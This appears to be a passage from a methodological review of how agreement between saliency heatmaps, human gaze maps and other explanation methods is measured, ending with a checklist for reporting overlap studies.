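Tinauer and colleagues' study shows how networks can produce similar maps because they share a shortcut. Turning the brain-only scans black and white removed the texture of the grey and white matter, yet accuracy, originally 82%, stayed between 78% and 82%, and the heatmaps remained fairly close to the reference. The researchers conclude that the networks relied on volume and on the outline of the brain, which skull-stripping makes sharper. The agreement between the heatmaps helps show what the networks have in common, but it doesn't make the outline a sound basis for diagnosing Alzheimer's disease.

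The instructions for producing a map can also create agreement. Wang and Vallejo asked GPT-4o to predict human gaze, told it to give high weights to faces, vehicles and hazards, and recommended a mild centre bias. They call the resulting maps "risk heatmaps" and suggest that the model may share people's tendency to attend to danger. The overlap with gaze shows that GPT-4o can follow the instructions reasonably well, but not that it would pick out the same regions if asked what was dangerous.

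Low agreement is just as ambiguous. In *Unifying VXAI*, a review of 362 publications on evaluating explanations, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) point out that an odd-looking map may come from a faulty explanation method or from a faulty model, and that people can't reliably tell which. They also warn that an explanation may be plausible to people but not faithful to the model, or the reverse. A map that matches human gaze is plausible, but testing its faithfulness requires experiments on the model, such as covering the highlighted pixels and measuring the change in the output.

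Practitioners have no settled way to resolve disagreements between explanations. Krishna and colleagues showed people pairs of explanations of the same prediction and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or didn't know what to do.

The amount of disagreement researchers find depends partly on how they measure it. For one tabular dataset with only seven features, Krishna and colleagues compared the top five. Any two lists of five out of seven share at least three features, so feature agreement can't fall below 0.6, and random lists would average 0.71. On photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 across superpixels, while two gradient methods, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, had a correlation of 0.001 across pixels. Krishna and colleagues suggest that the size of the image units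 may explain the difference. It may, but LIME and KernelSHAP are also similar methods that both hide segments and fit a linear model to the results, so the comparison can't separate the effect of unit size from the effect of this similarity.

### The truck, the monkey and Score-CAM

In the truck image, both maps could be right even though they don't overlap. The banner of peppers catches the eye, while the wheels, as Truong and colleagues argue, help people tell vehicles apart. The maps measure different things, and the overlap score of zero is a meaningful result.

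The monkey's result is less clear. Its heatmap doesn't highlight the face, although Truong and colleagues say their heatmaps pick out animal faces well. The overlap score of 0 could mean that people compared this monkey with the other animals on different grounds, or that the heatmap is unreliable for this picture.

Truong and colleagues recommend making the heatmap with both versions of VGG-16 and looking closely at pictures where the two conflict. They found that the heatmaps tended to match less well when at least one network was unsure how to classify the image. The correlation was weak, between −0.04 and −0.34 depending on the category, so a confident classification does not guarantee a stable heatmap. A stronger test would be to cover the monkey's face, or the truck's wheels, and ask people to judge the similarities again. If the heatmap is right, covering the wheels should change the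 judgements more than covering the banner.

Truong and colleagues consider such mismatches theoretically important because they separate what catches the eye from what matters in a comparison. The truck is an example of this, but the two pictures are extreme cases that the researchers selected, so they can't show how common such a separation is.

For the comparison with Score-CAM, Truong and colleagues used the 57 animal pictures for which all three of them accepted VGG-16's top label, because Score-CAM's results make sense only for correctly classified images. The mean correlation between the two methods' feature-map scores was 0.28. A quarter of the pictures had correlations of 0.17 or less, a quarter had 0.37 or more, and the highest was 0.64.

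Truong and colleagues find this unsurprising because the methods have different aims. Score-CAM is meant to find features that separate one class from the others, such as horses from everything else, while alignment importance is meant to find features that matter when people compare one animal with another. Noise may also have lowered the correlation. The average alignment-importance score of a feature map rarely exceeded 0.001, so small errors in the human judgements could easily change the order of the scores.

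Two heatmaps can overlap well even if the correlation between their scores is only 0.28. Suppose two feature maps both respond only to the animal's head. If one method gives all its weight to the first and the other to the second, their scores disagree completely but their heatmaps highlight the same place. The correlation also includes features with negative alignment-importance scores, which the heatmap leaves out. Comparing Score-CAM with predicted gaze and alignment importance on the same scale would require thresholding all three heatmaps in the same way.

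### Overlap and what viewers see

IoU was linked to acceptance in Zhao and colleagues' experiment, which suggests that it partly reflects perceived alignment. But people more readily accepted maps that covered too much than maps that covered too little, a difference that precision and recall show better than IoU does.

Zhao and colleagues asked participants to consider whether the highlighted regions largely covered the object, whether they were largely limited to it, and whether they covered its most characteristic parts. Recall corresponds to the first of these and precision to the second. Counting pixels can't capture the third, because ten pixels on a beagle's face count the same as ten on its flank.

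People were also more likely to accept a map whose values clustered near two levels, one high and one low, than one with many intermediate values. Two maps with the same top pixels can therefore look different to a viewer.

These results come from GradCAM maps and comparisons with a visible object. They may not hold for comparisons between two heatmaps, since neither has an obvious boundary to match. Perceived alignment can also mislead people about the model. In one of Zhao and colleagues' illustrations, a map covers a beagle well enough for a viewer to expect the label "beagle", although the model might label the image "grass".

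### Whether a ranking holds from image to image

One method can have a higher average score than another and still score lower on many individual images. On the chest X-rays, Score-CAM had a mean correlation with gaze of 0.35 and GradCAM had 0.15, with standard deviations of 0.19 and 0.28. If the two methods' scores varied independently and followed bell curves, Score-CAM would have the higher correlation on about 72% of the images. The same calculation for Gemini Pro and GPT-4o puts Gemini Pro ahead on only about 63% of the pictures. The true shares could be higher if the two methods' scores rise and fall together because the same images are hard for both.

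The choice of measure can change which images appear to match best. In Wang and Vallejo's study, GPT-4o had its highest Pearson correlation and NSS on one picture, but its highest AUC and lowest KL divergence on another. The changes can be even larger across kinds of image. By Jensen-Shannon similarity, Vision Mamba was the closest to gaze on X-rays and the furthest from it on birds and faces.

A simple remedy is to report the percentage of images on which each method wins, alongside the mean difference. A method that wins on 95% of images is a safe choice for a new image of the same kind, while one that wins on 60% may be better on average but is much less reliable for any single image.

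### What to report

To let readers check an overlap figure, a study should state:

- **The maps:** the model, the explanation method, the class or question each map explains, and the treatment of negative scores.
- **The preparation:** the crop, the original and final grid sizes, and any blurring.
- **The cut:** the rule for each map, the share of pixels actually kept, and the treatment of ties.
- **The measure:** its formula, and which map is the predictor.
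- **The average:** the number of images, any exclusions, how the study combined the images, and the spread of the per-image overlaps.
- **The references:** the shuffled baseline and, if possible, the overlap between two repeated or equivalent maps.
- **A second measure:** at least one that uses the original scores, chosen before seeing the results.
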